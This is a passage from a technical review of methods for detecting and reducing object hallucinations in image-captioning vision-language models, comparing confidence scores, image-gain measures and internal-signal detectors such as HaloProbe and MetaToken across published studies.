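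But CCP may also remove uncertainty that a detector needs. Alternative claims in a biography exclude each other, because a person has only one year of birth, but objects in an image rarely do. At "backpack", the model also gave some probability to "bag", "helmet" and "basket", all of which could lie next to a backpack. If the entailment model treats "bag" as a synonym and the other two as neutral, CCP for the backpack is 0.65 ÷ 0.65, or 1.00. The real bicycle gets 0.92, so the hallucinated backpack still appears more likely to be real. The model's uncertainty about the backpack may have shown up only as probability on other objects, which CCP discards as uncertainty about what to mention next.

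## When does a model invent an object with high confidence?

Removing false alarms does not help detect objects that a model hallucinates with high confidence. These hallucinations can occur when a scene is familiar and the preceding words strongly suggest a particular object. For example, after "A plate of food with broccoli and a", a model might give "fork" a probability of 0.80 even if the image shows no fork, because the word would be natural there in almost any description of a meal. The real objects in the caption about the man and his dog all have probabilities of 0.80 or lower, so an NLL threshold that flags the fork would flag them too.

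### Errors that match a language model

The broccoli caption is a real example from Rohrbach and colleagues, whose captioning system hallucinated the fork. To find out where such errors come from, they trained two more models. An image model predicted which COCO objects were in the image without writing any text, and a language model predicted each word of a caption from the words before it, without the image. They then scored each object word w in two ways:

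image consistency = P(w | image)

language consistency = 1 ÷ (rank of w among the language model's predictions)

For the broccoli image, the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, but no fork. The language model ranked "fork" first for the last word, followed by "spoon" and "bowl", so "fork" has a language consistency of 1.

The researchers compared several versions of one captioning system, each with different parts removed. The versions that hallucinated more made errors consistent with the language model, while the better versions' errors were more consistent with the image model. Another system's errors shifted from the first kind to the second during training, which suggests that captioning systems learn to write fluently before they learn to use the image.

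The words "sitting" and "top" often preceded hallucinated dining tables, as "kitchen" did sinks and "laying" did beds. Real objects in the image had similar effects, with cats leading to hallucinated laptops and dogs to hallucinated chairs.

Hallucinations also became more common when the researchers split COCO so that object pairs in the test captions never appeared together in the training captions. The share of captions with a hallucination rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for one system and from 15.4% to 21.3% for another. We would expect this if the systems had memorised which objects go together, although unfamiliar combinations may also be harder to recognise.

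These results show that a separate language model would have made many of the same errors, but not how much probability the captioning systems themselves gave to the hallucinated words.

### Objects that often appear together

In the LURE paper, Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly a caption's hallucinated objects are associated with the other objects it mentions:

CoScore = Σᵢ Σⱼ |S(i) ∩ S(j)| ÷ (|S(i)| + |S(j)|)

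Here i runs over the hallucinated objects in the caption, j runs over all the other objects in it, and S(i) is the set of descriptions that mention object i. If 300 descriptions mention a fork, 500 mention a plate and 200 mention both, the pair adds 200 ÷ 800, or 0.25. A pair can add at most 0.5, when the two objects always appear together.

Captions with hallucinations tended to have higher scores than captions without them. This is weak evidence, because the formula as written gives every caption without hallucinations a score of 0. The score also rises with the number of objects in a caption, even if the associations between them are no stronger. Comparing hallucinated and real objects in the same caption would be more informative.

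The paper's theorem about co-occurrence uses the same kind of simple classifiers as its theorem about uncertainty. The classifier for a second object adds the first object's score to its own evidence and predicts the second object if the total is above zero. For example, if a plate contributes 2 and the evidence about a fork contributes −1, the total is 1, so the classifier predicts a fork despite the evidence against it. According to the theorem, the classifier makes fewer errors on the second object if the two objects appear together less often in training. This illustrates how one object could make another seem certain, but the theorem assumes that the scores add up and does not show that they do in real models.

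### Hallucinations that remain when the image is blank

Chen and colleagues tested more directly which hallucinations come from the text. They fed each caption back into the model that wrote it, with a plain grey image in place of the original, and checked the model's top prediction at each hallucinated object. If the top prediction was still the same token, they called the hallucination language-based. Otherwise, they called it image-sensitive. The fork would be language-based if "fork" remained the most likely word after "broccoli and a". If a model had mistaken a blurry cushion for a cat, "cat" would probably no longer be the top prediction, so the hallucination would be image-sensitive.

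The researchers then measured how well each detector found the two kinds of hallucination. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the results were very different:

- **Language-based hallucinations:** All five internal-signal scores did better than NLL and entropy, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. Even an object's position in the caption was a better detector than NLL and entropy.
- **Image-sensitive hallucinations:** NLL and entropy matched the best internal-signal score and beat some of the others by up to 0.11.

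The pattern was similar on the other models. For Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, NLL and entropy did better than all five internal-signal scores on image-sensitive hallucinations. For the newer Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, the internal-signal scores' advantage still came mostly from language-based hallucinations, especially for the two attention-based scores, SVAR and PAS. Output-only scores therefore seem to do worse in overall comparisons largely because of hallucinations that the text alone can produce.

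The image-sensitive group, however, includes both objects that the model misread and hallucinations that came partly from the text and partly from the image. Some words may have changed only because a grey rectangle is unlike the images the model was trained on. Chen and colleagues argue that this problem does not affect the language-based group, because the model still predicts those objects when given the rectangle.

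Language-based hallucinations do not always have high confidence either. The test checks whether the word is still the top prediction with a grey image, and a word can be the top prediction with a probability of only 0.30. But a word that passes this test will often have a high probability with the real image. The test therefore probably sorts hallucinations partly by confidence, which would by itself make NLL perform worse on the language-based group.

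The caption also depends on the image. The model wrote "broccoli" because it had processed a picture of food, and the word stays in the text when the image turns grey. "Language-based" therefore means that the earlier text is enough to produce the object, even if the image also influenced which object appeared.

Finally, the test requires greedy decoding. With sampling, the written word may not have been the top prediction with the original image, so a different top prediction with the grey image would not show that the image mattered.

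### Why do scores that depend on the image miss these hallucinations?

NLL and entropy miss the hallucinations that come from the text, which may seem odd given the earlier result that both fell to about chance with a grey image.

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, split a word's log-probability into two parts, which helps to explain this:

log P(word | image, text) = log P(word | text) + image gain

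image gain = log [P(word | image, text) ÷ P(word | text)]

A word's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the sum of two terms, the language prior and how much the image raises the word's log-probability. A strong prior can therefore produce a low NLL even if the image adds almost nothing.

The table shows four invented examples from different captions. The "cat" is really a cushion.

| Object | Label | Probability with image | Probability without image | NLL with image | Image gain |
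|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | real | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 3.40 |
| plate | real | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| fork | hallucinated | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| cat | hallucinated | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 2.30 |

Without the image, the dog has the lowest probability, followed by the cat, the fork and the plate. A detector that treats low probabilities as suspect ranks two of the four pairs of real and hallucinated objects correctly, for an AUROC of 50%. With the image, the dog's probability rises above the cat's, which raises the AUROC to 75%. But the hallucinated fork still has a higher probability than the real dog. NLL can therefore do no better than chance without the image and, even with it, miss a hallucination that the language prior strongly favors.

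The grey-image test also helps explain why the internal-signal scores do better on language-based hallucinations. IC fell to about chance, and CL and GLSim mostly fell to slightly above it, so these three scores do seem to draw on the image, and the caption's wording seems to influence them less. But SVAR and PAS kept most of their accuracy on LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Their advantage on these models may come from the object's position in the caption, since language-based hallucinations may tend to come late.

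### Do most words depend on the image?

Sun and colleagues found that removing the image left many of LLaVA-1.5-7B's distributions largely unchanged. This may not conflict with the fall to chance, because their result covers every token of a single caption, while a detector uses only the tokens that name objects.

A larger study found that many object words don't depend much on the image either. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, had a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images. They then compared each token's probability, p, with its probability when noise covered almost all of the image, p′:

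visual dependence = (p − p′) ÷ max(p, p′)

They called a token image-invariant if this value was between −0.25 and 0.25, image-positive if it was higher and image-negative if it was lower. Visual dependence always rises with the ratio p ÷ p′, so it gives the same ranking of objects as image gain computed with a noise image instead of no image. Values of ±0.25 correspond to image gains of about ±0.29 nats. In the table above, the plate and the fork would be image-invariant, and the dog and the cat would be image-positive.

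Most real objects and most hallucinated ones were image-invariant. This is compatible with the NLL results, because a minority of objects can account for all of a detector's accuracy above chance. Suppose the image raises the probabilities of 40% of the real objects above those of every hallucinated object, while the other 60% are indistinguishable from hallucinated ones. The AUROC is then 0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 50%, or 70%. Without the image, it falls to 50%, although the probabilities of most objects have not changed.

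Shen and colleagues also found that about 95% of hallucinations came within three tokens of an image-invariant token, but only about half came that close to an image-positive one. They take this as a sign that the hallucinations come from language generation. But most tokens are image-invariant, so nearly every word in a caption, hallucinated or not, has one nearby.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the image

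One way to catch confident hallucinations is to score each object by its image gain and treat low values as suspect. In the table, the image raises the dog's probability from 0.02 to 0.60, a gain of 3.40 nats. It raises the fork's probability only from 0.75 to 0.80, a gain of 0.06 nats. By this score the fork is the most suspect of the four objects, although by NLL it looked safer than the dog.

This requires running the model again. With a blank image in place of the original, one extra pass over the finished caption gives the probabilities at every token. But the model's output for a blank image may not be a good estimate of what it would predict from the text alone.

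Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, instead estimated the text-only prediction by averaging the model's output over many other images. For COCO they used 80 images, one chosen at random for each object category, which takes 81 times as much computation as writing the caption. They tested three ways of comparing the outputs:

- **Entropy difference:** how much the original image lowers the entropy of the next token.
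- **KL divergence:** a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.
- **Logit difference:** how much higher the written token's logit is with the original image than its average with the other images.

The entropy difference can miss a large effect of the image. If the image changes the probabilities of "fork" and "spoon" from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.10 and 0.90, the entropy stays the same. KL divergence would detect the change, but its value does not depend on which word the model wrote. Only the logit difference is specific to the written word.

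The table shows the AUROC of each score on captions written with greedy decoding. The average also includes results for the same three models on Pascal VOC, an image collection with 20 object categories.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | MiniGPT-4, COCO | Shikra, COCO | Average with Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 56.5% | 62.1% | 54.3% | 62.2% |
| Entropy | 71.7% | 69.8% | 71.4% | 67.4% |
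| Entropy difference | 71.7% | 84.0% | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| KL divergence | 73.8% | 86.5% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Logit difference | 76.6% | 88.1% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| PAS | 84.2% | 85.6% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

The logit difference had an average AUROC 20 points higher than NLL and 15 points higher than entropy. This is good evidence that comparing the outputs with and without the right image adds information. But on COCO images, the gain over entropy ranged from about 5 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B to 18 on MiniGPT-4. NLL also did worse on LLaVA-1.5-7B here than in the two studies compared earlier.

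The logit difference is close but not identical to the image gain, because the image gain also includes the change in energy. If the image raises every logit by the same amount, the logit difference rises but the image gain is zero.

PAS, the paper's attention-based score, did better still on average and needed no extra passes. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues suggest that averaging over a limited set of images gives a noisy estimate of the text-only prediction. Chen and colleagues later found that PAS depends almost entirely on an object's position on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Its lead may therefore not mean that it is better at checking objects against the image.

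Position could also help the logit difference. Longer text may make more objects predictable without the image, which would lower the image gain of late objects, both real and hallucinated. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues do not include position as a baseline in their main comparison, so it is unclear how much this matters.

VisER follows the same idea without running the model again. One of its two parts uses the model's internal representations, instead of probabilities, to compare how strongly the image and the earlier text support an object. On COCO captions from eight models, VisER averaged an AUROC of about 83%, compared with about 65% for NLL and 64% for entropy. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues did not estimate the image gain itself, so these results don't show how well that measure would work.

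Sun and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model converts into its output probabilities, with and without the image. They trained a small classifier to recognise tokens in inaccurate passages of the model's captions. Its F1 score for those tokens was 63.8% using hidden states computed without the image, 66.1% using those computed with it, and 71.7% using the difference between the two. The classifier did nearly as well without the image as with it, probably because it had learned that later passages are more often wrong. The improvement from using the difference is therefore more informative than the 71.7% itself.

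### What the comparison gets wrong

An object with a low image gain may still be in the image. The plate in the earlier table has a gain of only 0.12 because a description of a meal makes "plate" likely even without the image. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this problem and may penalise correct descriptions that match common patterns in the training data.

*NoLan* (2026) goes further and defines a hallucination as a response that is almost independent of the image. Under that definition, a correct mention of the plate could count as a hallucination, while mistaking the cushion for a cat would not. Low dependence on the image may cause hallucination, but CHAIR scores are based on whether the object is there, and most people would judge a caption the same way.

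Shen and colleagues' results suggest that predictable real objects are common. A detector that flagged every object with an image gain below 0.29 nats would catch most of the hallucinated objects in their captions, but it would also flag most of the real ones. A more precise ranking might still separate some hallucinated objects from real ones, as it does the fork (0.06) from the plate (0.12).

The image can also raise the probability of an object that is not there. In one example from VisER, a skateboarder's poles and body position led a model to mention a ski. A familiar scene can have the same effect. Suppose a model has written "There is also a" and gives "microwave" a probability of 0.02 without an image and 0.50 with a picture of a kitchen. The image gain is 3.2 nats, almost as high as the gain for the real dog, although the model may only have recognised the kitchen.

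*Same Attention, Different Truths* roughly estimates how often hallucinations depend on a particular part of the image. The researchers covered the regions that had received the most attention when LLaVA-1.5-7B named a hallucinated object, then had the model describe the image again. Across 500 images, about two thirds of the hallucinations disappeared. The researchers attribute these to ambiguous regions, such as a round, ceramic-like area that the model called a bowl, and the remaining third to expectations about the scene, as when a model mentions a microwave in a kitchen that doesn't have one.

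The third of hallucinations that remained may still have depended on the image. For example, the model could still recognise a kitchen when one part of it was covered. The image gain could therefore be high for some of these hallucinations, as well as for many of the objects that came from ambiguous regions.

### How common are confident hallucinations?

None of these studies counts how many hallucinated objects a model writes with a probability above some high threshold, such as 0.90. The AUROCs reported by Chen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of a related number, the share of hallucinated objects with lower entropy than the typical real object. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an AUROC of 72% corresponds to a share of about a fifth. The share would be about 9% for InstructBLIP and 28% for InternVL2 on COCO, and about 41% for Qwen3-VL on Objects365.

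"Confident" can also describe a model's answers to questions. *CLOSE* (2026) calls a hallucination confident if the model gives "yes" a probability of at least 0.5 when asked whether the object is in the image. Asking this question would not catch them, but a scorer that uses the model's hidden states placed 68% to 82% of these hallucinations among the riskiest 35% of object mentions, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model also confirmed.

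*TruthLens* reports that real and hallucinated objects are clearly separable in a model's hidden states but much less so in its output distributions, so the output probabilities seem to lose some of this information. A model could therefore write "fork" with a probability of 0.80 when the image contains no fork, even though its hidden states differ from those for a real fork.

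## What do confidence scores add when combined with other signals?

NLL and entropy cannot flag a hallucinated fork that the model writes with a probability of 0.80, so a detector needs other signals. Those signals also miss some hallucinations, and confidence scores may catch some of these. To find out, researchers train a small classifier on several signals and measure how much worse it does without the confidence scores.

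### MetaToken

The MetaToken classifier, which Fieback and colleagues published in 2024, uses 42 numbers for each object. Eight come from the output probabilities:

- the log-probability of the object's name
- the running total of log-probabilities from the start of the caption to the object
- that total divided by the number of tokens so far
- the entropy
- four other measures of the distribution, such as the margin

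Another 32 measure attention from the object's first token to the image, one for each attention head. The last two are the object's relative position and the number of times the caption mentions it.

The researchers had four models from 2023 describe 5,000 images from COCO and 5,000 from BDD100K, a collection of street scenes. They labelled the objects with CHAIR, trained the classifier on 80% of the captions and tested it on the rest. The table shows AUROCs for logistic regression, which adds up the inputs with learned weights. The classifiers in the NLL and entropy columns use only NLL or only entropy as input.

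| Model | NLL, COCO | Entropy, COCO | MetaToken, COCO | NLL, BDD100K | Entropy, BDD100K | MetaToken, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 73.5% | 65.5% | 89.9% | 63.3% | 54.3% | 87.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 71.8% | 66.0% | 88.4% | 63.3% | 57.8% | 85.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.3% | 60.8% | 88.2% | 63.8% | 64.0% | 90.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.5% | 62.7% | 90.1% | 61.3% | 56.6% | 87.5% |

MetaToken beat the better single score by 16 to 21 points on COCO and by 22 to 27 on BDD100K. Gradient boosting, which can also learn how inputs interact, added up to 2.3 points more. Adding a similarity score from CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, raised the AUROC of logistic regression on COCO by 1.7 and 2.5 points for the two models tested this way.

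These results show that the 42 inputs work much better together than NLL or entropy alone. They don't show how much confidence contributes, because the researchers did not test a version without it. They ranked the inputs with LASSO, a form of linear regression that keeps most weights at zero and adds the most useful inputs first. The table gives some of the average ranks, with the 32 attention values counted as one input.

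| Input | Average rank out of 11 |
|---|---|
| number of mentions | 1.4 |
| attention to the image | 2.1 |
| running total of log-probabilities | 3.6 |
| log-probability of the object's name | 5.1 |
| entropy | 7.3 |
| relative position | 8.8 |

Four inputs were usually enough for a high AUPRC. Position ranked last even though it is a strong detector by itself, probably because the running total already contains much of the same information. Every token adds a negative number to the total, so an average of −0.5 nats per token would give −5 by the tenth token and −10 by the twentieth. The running total was the highest-ranked confidence input, but it may have been useful mainly as a measure of position. Attention also had an advantage in this ranking because the researchers represented it by the largest of its 32 weights.

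Entropy was more useful with beam search than with nucleus sampling. Its AUROC was 71.3% with beam search and 65.5% with nucleus sampling on InstructBLIP, and 72.6% and 66.0% on mPLUG-Owl. LASSO gave it a nonzero weight only for the beam-search captions. Fieback and colleagues found that sampling raised entropy overall, so the values for real and hallucinated objects overlapped more. Sampling also sometimes picks an unlikely word when another is much more probable, and entropy does not depend on which word is picked.

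### Classifiers that use only token probabilities

Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, tested how well a classifier can detect hallucinations without using attention. They collected 350 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, each with at least one hallucination. From each description, annotators wrote four short statements, such as "There is a handbag", and marked whether each was true. Of the 1,400 statements, 42.9% were hallucinated. Some of these described a wrong colour, size or relationship rather than an invented object.

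For each statement, the researchers computed the mean, standard deviation, mean logarithm and other summary statistics of the token probabilities in the matching part of the description. They trained three standard kinds of classifier on 1,000 statements at a time and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

They also asked two vision-language models whether each statement was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. One check used the LLaVA model that had written the description, and the other used PaliGemma. The table shows the AUROC of logistic regression with and without the token probabilities. For a single check without them, it shows the AUROC of the check itself.

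| Other input | Without token probabilities | With token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.0% (guessing) | 60.6% |
| LLaVA's check | 63.2% | 65.1% |
| PaliGemma's check | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| both checks | 77.2% | 77.1% |

Token probabilities came within 2.6 points of LLaVA's check. The paper's text gives the gap as 1.3 points, but its results table supports the larger figure. The probabilities are still useful because they are available as soon as the model has written the text, while a check requires another run of the model for every statement. Combining the probabilities with LLaVA's check raised the AUROC by 1.9 points over the check alone. Adding them to PaliGemma's check raised it by only 0.4 points, and adding them to the two checks together gave no improvement.

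The AUROC of 60.6% is lower than most results for single objects, but the task is different. The statistics cover a whole sentence or clause, so one doubtful word has little effect on them. Every description also contains a hallucination, so the classifier cannot benefit from entirely correct descriptions.

Azachi and colleagues also ran each description through the model without the image. The probabilities with and without the image had an average rank correlation of about 0.75 within a statement. Adding statistics from the text-only run raised the AUROC from 60.6% to 61.5%. In a separate test with the raw probabilities as inputs, subtracting the text-only values worked better than using both sets. This fits the idea behind image gain, that a word's probability is more informative after removing the part that the text alone explains.

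### How do scores based on internal signals compare?

Later detectors mostly rely on hidden states or attention. Chen and colleagues compared NLL and entropy with five scores of this kind:

- **IC (internal confidence)** uses the model's output layer to convert the hidden states of each image patch into probabilities for words. The score is the highest probability that any patch, at any layer, gives to the object's word. A low value is suspect.
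- **CL (Contextual Lens)** compares the hidden state of the object's token with those of the image patches. It takes the highest similarity it finds, and a low value is suspect.
- **GLSim** picks the patches that most strongly predict the object's word and averages their similarity to the object's token. It combines this with the similarity between the object's token and the last token of the prompt. Again, a low value is suspect.
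- **SVAR** adds up the attention from the object's token to the image over a range of layers. Low attention is suspect.
- **PAS** adds up the attention from the object's token to the earlier words of the caption. High attention is suspect, because it leaves less for the image.

The table gives the average results for the six main models.

| Score | AUROC, COCO | AUPRC, COCO | AUROC, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
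| NLL | 70.3% | 41.0% | 63.9% |
| Entropy | 71.9% | 42.2% | 64.4% |
| IC | 76.2% | 48.1% | 66.9% |
| CL | 73.2% | 43.4% | 61.8% |
| GLSim | 79.5% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| SVAR | 81.3% | 50.4% | 70.1% |
| PAS | 81.2% | 48.7% | 68.6% |
| Position | 79.7% | 45.5% | 66.0% |

All five have a higher average AUROC than entropy on COCO, but their results vary more from model to model. On Qwen3-VL, entropy (68.5%) beats CL (67.4%) and GLSim (64.7%). On Gemma 4, CL scores 53.9%, close to chance. CL also did worst with Gemma 4's hidden states when the researchers used them to check other models' captions, so the problem seems to lie in those hidden states rather than in Gemma 4's captions. On the two newer models, Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, entropy averages 69.9%, ahead of IC (68.5%) and CL (67.5%).

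The comparison also slightly favours most of the internal-signal scores. CL, GLSim, SVAR and PAS each require a choice of layers, and Chen and colleagues used 500 labelled images to choose the layers wherever the original papers gave no settings, while NLL and entropy have no settings to tune.

Confidence can still be useful in a combination even if its AUROC is lower. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores that track position have rank correlations of at least 0.69 with one another, so combining two of them adds little. NLL and entropy are only weakly correlated with most of these scores.

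### How HaloProbe combines its evidence

HaloProbe, a detector by Zohrabi and colleagues, combines attention and confidence with an object's position and repetition. Position and repetition are easy for a classifier to learn, and real objects far outnumber hallucinated ones. A classifier trained in the usual way might therefore rely on these shortcuts and learn little from the model's internal signals. To prevent this, HaloProbe uses two separate networks.

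For LLaVA-1.5, the first network, f, uses 4,102 inputs to estimate the probability that an object is real. Of these, 4,096 measure how much attention each of 1,024 attention heads gives to the 20 most attended image patches, and how evenly it is spread, at two steps of writing. Three more are the entropy, the largest logit and the maximum softmax probability. The last three are the object's position, its number of mentions and whether this mention is the first.

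During training, the researchers repeat examples of the rarer class until real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each combination of position and repetition. Position and repetition then can't predict the label by themselves, so f has to use attention and confidence. It still receives position and repetition because normal attention values depend on them, and including them lets HaloProbe avoid the reversed attention trend described earlier.

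The second network, g, uses only an object's position and number of mentions to estimate the probability that the object is real. It trains on the natural mix of objects, so it learns, for example, that objects mentioned later in a caption are more often hallucinated.

Bayes' rule gives the way to combine them. Let i be the attention and confidence inputs and e be position and repetition. The odds that an object is real are

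P(real | i, e) ÷ P(hallucinated | i, e) = [P(i | real, e) ÷ P(i | hallucinated, e)] × [P(real | e) ÷ P(hallucinated | e)]

The first factor is f ÷ (1 − f), because f trained on data where the two classes were equally common. The second is g ÷ (1 − g). Converting the odds back into a probability gives

P(real | i, e) = fg ÷ [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

Suppose an object comes early in a caption that mentions it several times, so g is 0.9. Its attention and confidence look more like those of a hallucination, so f is 0.3. The result is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or 0.79, and HaloProbe labels the object real. If the object came near the end and had a g of 0.6, the same f would give 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.28), or 0.39, and HaloProbe would label the object hallucinated.

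On a test set with the natural mix, balancing the training data barely changed how well f ranked objects, raising its AUROC from 92.2% to 92.3%. When the researchers also balanced the test set by position, balancing the training data raised f's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%. Balancing the training data therefore helps mainly when position is no longer a reliable guide.

### What confidence adds to HaloProbe

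Zohrabi and colleagues replaced groups of inputs with random noise to see how much each group mattered. In the table, "repetition" covers both the number of mentions and whether the mention is the first.

| Inputs left intact | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.1% | 84.6% |
| position, repetition | 81.7% | 83.9% |
| position, repetition, confidence | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| attention, confidence | 92.1% | 88.1% |
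| attention, position, repetition | 92.9% | 89.7% |
| all | 93.5% | 90.0% |

Confidence raises AUROC by 0.6 points when added to all the other inputs and by 1.1 points when added to position and repetition alone. Removing attention from the full detector lowers AUROC by 10.7 points. The gain from confidence is small even when the detector has no attention input that could overlap with it. If the detector's scores for real and hallucinated objects follow bell curves, both gains amount to moving the curves about 0.06 standard deviations further apart.

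HaloProbe's advantage over other detectors is harder to judge. Its published accuracy is 90.0%, compared with 50.6% for LURE's uncertainty score (NLL). But HaloProbe's figure comes from 500 random COCO images, while the figures for LURE's score and two other detectors come from 200 COCO images that other researchers had chosen because they provoke hallucinations. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of real and hallucinated objects, which probably differs between the two sets, although Zohrabi and colleagues consider the results directly comparable because all the images come from COCO. The fairest comparison is with a fourth detector, a small network that uses attention in the model's middle layers. Its AUROC was 90.2% on a different set of 500 random COCO images, compared with 93.5% for HaloProbe.

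### Adding confidence last

Chen and colleagues found a larger benefit from confidence. They trained logistic regression on captions of 5,000 COCO training images. They started with position alone, then added groups of scores, beginning with those most closely tied to position and ending with NLL and entropy. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B on the 5,000 validation images.

| Scores in the classifier | AUPRC |
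|---|---|
| position | 51% |
| + SVAR and PAS | 53% |
| + CL and GLSim | 61% |
| + IC | 66% |
| + NLL and entropy | 71% |

Each score's gain in this table depends on the order in which the scores were added. SVAR and PAS add little because position already contains most of their information, and they would have added much more if they had come first. NLL and entropy came last, so their 5 points are a gain over all the other signals combined. That is as much as IC added one step earlier, even though IC is the better detector when each score is used alone.

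An earlier result helps explain the gain. On this model, the internal-signal scores did best on hallucinations that the text alone could produce, while NLL and entropy did relatively well on those that changed with the image. Combining the two groups of scores can therefore detect more of both kinds.

NLL and entropy helped most on the two LLaVA models and less on InstructBLIP, Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. On Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, adding IC, NLL and entropy to the other scores made little difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that on newer models, the stronger scores may already contain the information in the weaker ones. Confidence was still useful by itself on these models, since entropy alone has a higher AUROC on Qwen3.5 than on Qwen3-VL.

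### Why do the two studies differ?

Part of the difference arises because AUPRC and AUROC are not on the same scale. Under the bell-curve assumption, the 5-point AUPRC gain from the last step on LLaVA-1.5-13B corresponds to a rise of two to three points in AUROC. That would move the two curves about 0.17 standard deviations further apart, compared with 0.06 for the 0.6-point AUROC gain in HaloProbe. The gain on LLaVA-1.5-13B is therefore nearly three times as large, although the raw numbers differ by a factor of about eight.

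Repeated mentions could explain some of the remaining difference. Chen and colleagues score only the first mention of each object, while HaloProbe also scores later mentions, where confidence does little to distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones. HaloProbe can also identify many real objects from repetition alone, which leaves fewer cases where confidence can help.

The two classifiers also combine confidence with different attention inputs. The final step of the ensemble takes eight inputs, including NLL, entropy and attention scores summed over many heads. HaloProbe uses the heads separately, which gives it much more detailed information about attention. Some of this detail may overlap with confidence, but that cannot explain why confidence also added so little when the researchers replaced attention with noise.

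The noise itself may be the cause, because HaloProbe had to find three useful values among thousands of random ones using captions of only 2,500 images. Zohrabi and colleagues also report no error bars for these tests, so chance could explain part of a difference as small as 0.6 points.

HaloProbe's choice of confidence measures probably matters less. It leaves out NLL, but with greedy decoding the maximum softmax probability contains the same information. Model size is also an unlikely cause, because HaloProbe's test used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and the ensemble gained from NLL and entropy on that version too.

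Confidence may be more useful when a detector has no access to attention or hidden states, as with a commercial model that returns only text and token probabilities. HaloProbe's 82.8% is the closest measurement, but the noise may have lowered it. A simpler classifier's performance can be roughly estimated by assuming that position and repetition together have an AUROC of 81.7%, that entropy has one of 73.4%, as it does for first mentions on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and that both signals follow bell curves. If the two signals were uncorrelated among real objects and among hallucinated ones, combining them would give about 86%. A correlation of 0.3 within each group would reduce that to about 84%, removing about half of the gain.

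## Can confidence flags be used to correct captions?

A program can respond to a low-confidence object by choosing a different caption, rewriting the doubtful part or deleting the object from the caption, and all three methods have reduced hallucinations. Confidence accounted for most of the improvement in the early systems that chose among captions, but only about a fifth in a rewriting system from 2023, and probably less in a deletion system from 2026.

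### Penalising uncertainty during beam search

In 2021, Xiao and Wang subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from the log-probability that beam search uses to rank partial captions:

score = log p(y | x) − λ × u(y | x)

Here x is the image, y is the partial caption, u is the uncertainty accumulated over its tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was tested with three measures of uncertainty: total entropy, epistemic uncertainty (the disagreement between five trained copies of the model) and aleatoric uncertainty (the copies' average entropy).

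The penalty favours captions that pass through more predictable steps. It can't single out a doubtful word, because the entropy at a step is the same whichever word the model picks. In one example, ordinary beam search produced a caption with a vase of flowers on a table, but the image had no table. With λ at 20, the caption became "a vase filled with lots of white flowers". With λ at 80, the caption also omitted the colour.

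The table shows results for BUTD, one of their four captioning models. Generic captions are sentences that don't describe the image at all.

| Penalty | λ | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated share | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| epistemic | 20 | 7,078 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| epistemic | 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| epistemic | 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| aleatoric | 1.0 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
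| aleatoric | 4.0 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

The strongest epistemic penalty removed about 170 hallucinated objects, but also about 670 real ones, or four real objects for each hallucinated one. Removing objects at random would have removed 17 real objects for each hallucinated one, so the penalty was better than chance at picking out hallucinations. The loss of real objects may matter little to readers, since the human captions of the same images mention only 6,114 objects.

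The aleatoric penalty was worse. When the penalty was strongest, more than a quarter of the captions were generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". Xiao and Wang suggest that this penalty rewards low entropy everywhere, regardless of the data. A stock sentence has very low entropy once the model has started it.

### Rejecting captions with a doubtful object

*Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* describes a method that leaves beam search alone and chooses among finished captions:

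1. The captioning model, OFA, writes 25 candidates and ranks them by log-probability.
2. Starting from the top, a program computes the confidence of every COCO object in the candidate.
3. If any object falls below a threshold, the program rejects the candidate and moves to the next.
4. It outputs the first candidate that passes. If none does, it outputs the original top caption.

Petryk and colleagues chose the threshold on separate validation images. They required 99% of the accepted objects to be real and, subject to that, accepted as many real objects as possible.

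Researchers tested two kinds of confidence with the vision-language model OFA. Raw confidence is the probability of the object's tokens. Learned confidence comes from a small extra network trained on human captions. For each image, the researchers cut a human caption off at a random point and had OFA predict the next token. They labelled the token correct if it matched the next word of any human caption with the same beginning. In their example, the captions that begin "a dog" continue with "sleeping", "asleep" or "laying", so the prediction "standing" counts as wrong. The network learned to predict these labels from the image, the predicted token and the words on both sides of it.

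The table shows the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, for three sizes of OFA. The last column is the reduction achieved with raw confidence divided by the reduction achieved with learned confidence.

| Model | Original | Raw confidence | Learned confidence | Raw ÷ learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
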